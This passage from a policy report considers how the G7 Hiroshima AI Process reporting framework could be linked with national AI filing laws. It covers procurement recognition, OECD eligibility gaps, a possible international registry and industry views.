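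At the Paris meeting, Japan's representative, State Minister Horiuchi, argued for bringing more developing countries into the Friends Group and using the new form to raise participation, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

Members support what the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) calls "the spirit of the HAIP", and everything they do in the group is voluntary. They announced an Action Plan in Tokyo on 16 March 2026, made up largely of workshops, seminars, training and shared websites. Three of its projects could help with a common format:

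- The OECD, Japan's communications ministry and Thailand's foreign ministry are leading workshops on the OECD's AI principles and the reporting framework.
- Japan and Singapore are leading work to map the Hiroshima Code of Conduct against a guide to AI governance from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries.
- Volunteers are studying how the Hiroshima process fits with their own governance frameworks. The leaders are Japan, Singapore and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea.

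The last project is the closest the group has to a mapping between the questionnaire and national rules, but it may not cover frontier models. Fayston plans a working paper on how the questionnaire matches school governance and accreditation. The paper could save other schools some work, but it won't help a regulator compare training runs. The ASEAN mapping covers more countries, although it compares one set of voluntary guidance with another.

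The only governments leading projects in the plan are those of Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt. The main filing laws outside China are in the EU, the United States and South Korea, but the EU and the US and South Korean governments lead no projects. Japan has no comparable filing duty, so it would have little to put into a registry. It can organise meetings and persuade other governments, but it would need partners with legal powers over frontier developers.

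### Does any government accept a HAIP report?

No known law or official guidance accepts a HAIP report as meeting a legal duty, or gives a supplier credit for one in public procurement. A less prominent document may do so, because ministries and local authorities issue many procurement rules, but such recognition is probably rare at best. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues were still asking Friends Group governments to consider how a good report could count in a supplier's favour.

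Japan would be a natural country to go first. In June 2026 it revised its guideline on how ministries buy and use generative AI, and the new rules took effect on 1 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines for procurement and utilisation of generative AI*. The guideline cites the Hiroshima principles and Code as background. Under its general rules, officials are to follow Japan's own AI Guidelines for Business. If Japan does ask suppliers for HAIP reports, the request would be in the detailed procurement checklists.

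The same rules include a good example of an assessment that has real influence on procurement. When ministries buy a cloud service that will handle confidential information, they must normally choose from a list of services that have passed a government security assessment, so suppliers have a strong commercial reason to get onto the list.

The OECD's list of HAIP reports could not serve this purpose today, because an organisation can join it without anyone checking its answers. A ministry could instead ask bidders to attach a HAIP report and then question them about it. This would save officials from writing their own questionnaire and give the reports regular readers. The G7 ministers in Paris discussed both procurement guidelines and the reporting framework, but did not connect them.

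### Supporters who could not report

In January 2026, organisations from 13 Friends Group countries could not use the framework their governments supported. Bogen and colleagues list them as Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. None met the OECD's country requirement through its own membership or adherence, although the three EU members might have qualified through the EU.

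The rule has had some odd results. Thailand's foreign ministry is helping to lead workshops on a form that Thai companies may not be allowed to submit. Kenya was a guest at the Paris meeting where ministers called for broader participation. The Friends Group has gained eight members since Bogen and colleagues counted, and organisations in some of those countries may not be allowed to submit the form either.

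The OECD may since have dropped the test. If it has not, Indonesia and Thailand are in the process of joining the OECD, and membership would satisfy the test. Other governments could satisfy it by adhering to the OECD's recommendation on AI.

Bogen and colleagues propose opening the framework to every Friends Group country, which they expect would bring in significant AI development in places such as Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. The argument for keeping the eligibility test is that it ties each report to a government that has formally accepted the OECD's principles, whereas joining the Friends Group takes only general support. But the OECD does not check the substance of reports from eligible countries either, so it would lose little by admitting the other Friends Group countries.

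A registry of national filings would need a different rule. The EU's law applies to developers that offer their models in Europe, wherever they have their headquarters. A government could therefore contribute information about a foreign developer whose own country had stayed out of the registry.

### A registry with or without China

Opening the framework to the whole Friends Group would not admit Chinese developers. China met none of the OECD's conditions but was not among the 13 members that Bogen and colleagues found shut out, so it cannot have belonged to the group when they counted. The Chinese government's view of the framework is unclear, but the government may see little reason to adopt a form that the G7 commissioned without China, particularly as Chinese developers already file with their own internet regulator.

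A registry without China would be easier to start. The EU and the American states already have filing laws, and a small group could agree more quickly on who may see confidential material. If the registry drew on compulsory filings, it could include Meta and xAI, which have never published a HAIP report. It would also have some information on Chinese models, because a Chinese developer that releases a large enough model in Europe has to file there.

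Such a registry could not rule out a secret training run in China, because European filings would cover only the models that Chinese companies chose to sell in Europe. American officials might also resist giving an international body details of American companies' runs if they received nothing comparable about Chinese ones.

The United Nations is the obvious host for a wider registry, because nearly every country is a member. It already has two new AI bodies. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates to serve three-year terms (Euronews, 2026). The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other interested groups. The United Nations planned for the panel to present its annual reports at the Dialogue, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

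The UN has been pressing for faster action. In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm" and was developing faster than governments could adapt, according to *From AI to 'killer robots'*, published by the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC). At the first Global Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July, Secretary-General António Guterres called for globally harmonised rules, according to the Miami Herald's *UN's Guterres warns AI outpacing oversight, urges global rules to protect children*. In November he went further and asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported.

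A registry could be part of that framework, but the UN would have to build it almost from nothing because neither of its AI bodies has the job of collecting company filings. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggests that the Dialogue work towards a roadmap for global AI governance, which would still leave governments to negotiate the details.

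The UN's role is also contested. Euronews quotes an objection that the scientific panel was "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate". People who object to a panel of experts would presumably object more to an office that held details of unreleased models. Even without that opposition, a year is very short, given that the UN took 22 years to get from its voluntary arms register to a binding treaty.

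The smaller registry therefore looks more achievable in the next few years, and it would hold more useful information. The UN would be better suited to a basic public list of each model's name, developer and release date, which countries could join without sharing secrets. China might accept that more readily than a G7 scheme, but it would do little to reveal a hidden training run.

### What companies want

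Companies have a reason to support a common format. A developer that sells in several markets may have to describe the same safety tests to the EU, California, its customers and the OECD, each time under different headings. If governments accepted one description, its staff could write it once.

Business at OECD, which represents employers and industry to the OECD, welcomed the framework in April 2025. Its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) praised the "common format", supported making different countries' rules work together, and stressed that companies report voluntarily and at their own discretion.

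Salesforce, an American business software company that has reported since 2025, makes a stronger case for a common approach. In *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026), Paula Goldman, who is responsible for ethical use at the company, treats conflicting national rules as the main regulatory obstacle to responsible use of AI. She complains that countries define risk and transparency differently. She also wants governments to play an active part in shaping AI, so she is not simply arguing for less regulation.

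Salesforce helped design both versions of the questionnaire. It sells AI agents to businesses that want to know they can trust them, so a published report probably helps it more than it would help a frontier developer already in high demand. Its complaint about duplication is still reasonable, and much smaller companies have fewer lawyers to deal with the problem.

Infosys and Microsoft have also promoted this idea. In February 2026, they co-hosted a session in New Delhi with the OECD and Japan's communications ministry on how to align national policies with shared expectations for transparency. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, participants discussed how voluntary reporting could "complement national policies".

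A single report for every government would be hard to keep voluntary. A company saves work when a government accepts the report instead of its own form. But the government will then want complete answers, a deadline and penalties for false statements, and the company will lose much of its discretion. If the report stays entirely voluntary, it remains an extra document for the company to write.

Governments could reduce the tension by requiring developers to report the information but letting them submit it on either the national form or a HAIP report. California already allows something similar for federal incident-reporting standards.

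Some of the framework's other supporters want enforceable rules. CAIDP belongs to the Partners' Community alongside the companies and welcomed the first reports as a "meaningful step". But in June 2025 it told G7 leaders that voluntary commitments would not provide enough legal clarity to protect human rights, and urged them to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law. Its main concern is people's rights, so the law it wants would probably deal more with discrimination and human oversight than with training compute.

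### The academic case for building on Hiroshima

Habuka and Socol de la Osa, two legal scholars at Japanese universities, set out a plan for a common framework in 2024. They compared AI regulation across the G7 with the Hiroshima Code and found them highly compatible. They suggest that G7 governments build the Code into their national standards, agree on a shared vocabulary for AI governance and bring their risk management standards closer together. They also suggest adding ways for people harmed by AI to seek redress.

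The shared vocabulary is the most useful of these ideas for a registry, because governments could agree on what "model", "incident" and "deployment" mean without giving up their own laws. But compatibility between principles is a fairly weak standard, since two governments can both believe in testing models before release and still ask for results in forms that nobody can combine. Habuka and Socol de la Osa were also writing before the OECD opened the questionnaire and before California and New York passed their laws.

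They present the Code as a way for democracies to advance human rights and the rule of law. This framing gives G7 members a shared reason to use the Code, but makes it harder to offer as a neutral format to governments that do not share those aims.

### Three possible routes

Governments could connect the Hiroshima framework with national filings in at least three ways. Only the procurement part of national recognition comes directly from a published proposal, by Bogen and colleagues. The rest of the table is this report's own combination of existing ideas, so the supporters listed have a reason to favour each route, but most have not endorsed it.

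| Route | How it would work | Who has reason to favour it | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public layer above confidential filings | Developers file sensitive details with governments and publish a matching HAIP report | Japan, the OECD and developers that already report | Some developers publish no HAIP report, and confidentiality rules limit what governments can share |
| National recognition | A government accepts a HAIP report for part of a legal duty, or gives credit for it in procurement | Companies that want to reuse one report; Bogen and colleagues, for procurement | Nobody checks the answers, and each government would have to change its own rules |
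| A separate registry with Hiroshima vocabulary | Governments create a new registry and take some of its definitions from the Code and questionnaire | The EU and other governments with filing laws; Habuka and Socol de la Osa support a shared vocabulary | Governments have not agreed on a host, funding, access or membership |

The public layer would require the least change. A developer could keep sending test results to the EU and incident reports to California, and use its HAIP report to explain to everyone else how it manages risk. The OECD could add a public list of each developer's filings, with dates but no confidential contents.

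But this alone would not give any government more confidential information than it has now. A Japanese official could see that the EU held a report on a model but would need a separate agreement to obtain it. The Trump administration might also object to a public list that showed which models it had examined.

A single government could start national recognition without waiting for the others. Next year, Japan could give bidders credit for a recent HAIP report without US or EU approval. Accepting a report under a filing law is harder. A regulator might accept the answers on staff training or board oversight, but it would still need separate information on each model. Companies might also give vaguer answers if a mistake on a voluntary form could lead to a fine.

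A separate registry could collect exactly the facts governments need, and the OECD would not have to turn a questionnaire for schools and metro operators into a form for frontier developers. China could adopt the same definitions without joining the Friends Group or endorsing the G7's Code. But this option needs the most agreement. The governments with the most to contribute would have to agree on who runs the registry and who may read it, and the United States would have to disclose enough about its testing for others to understand its entries.
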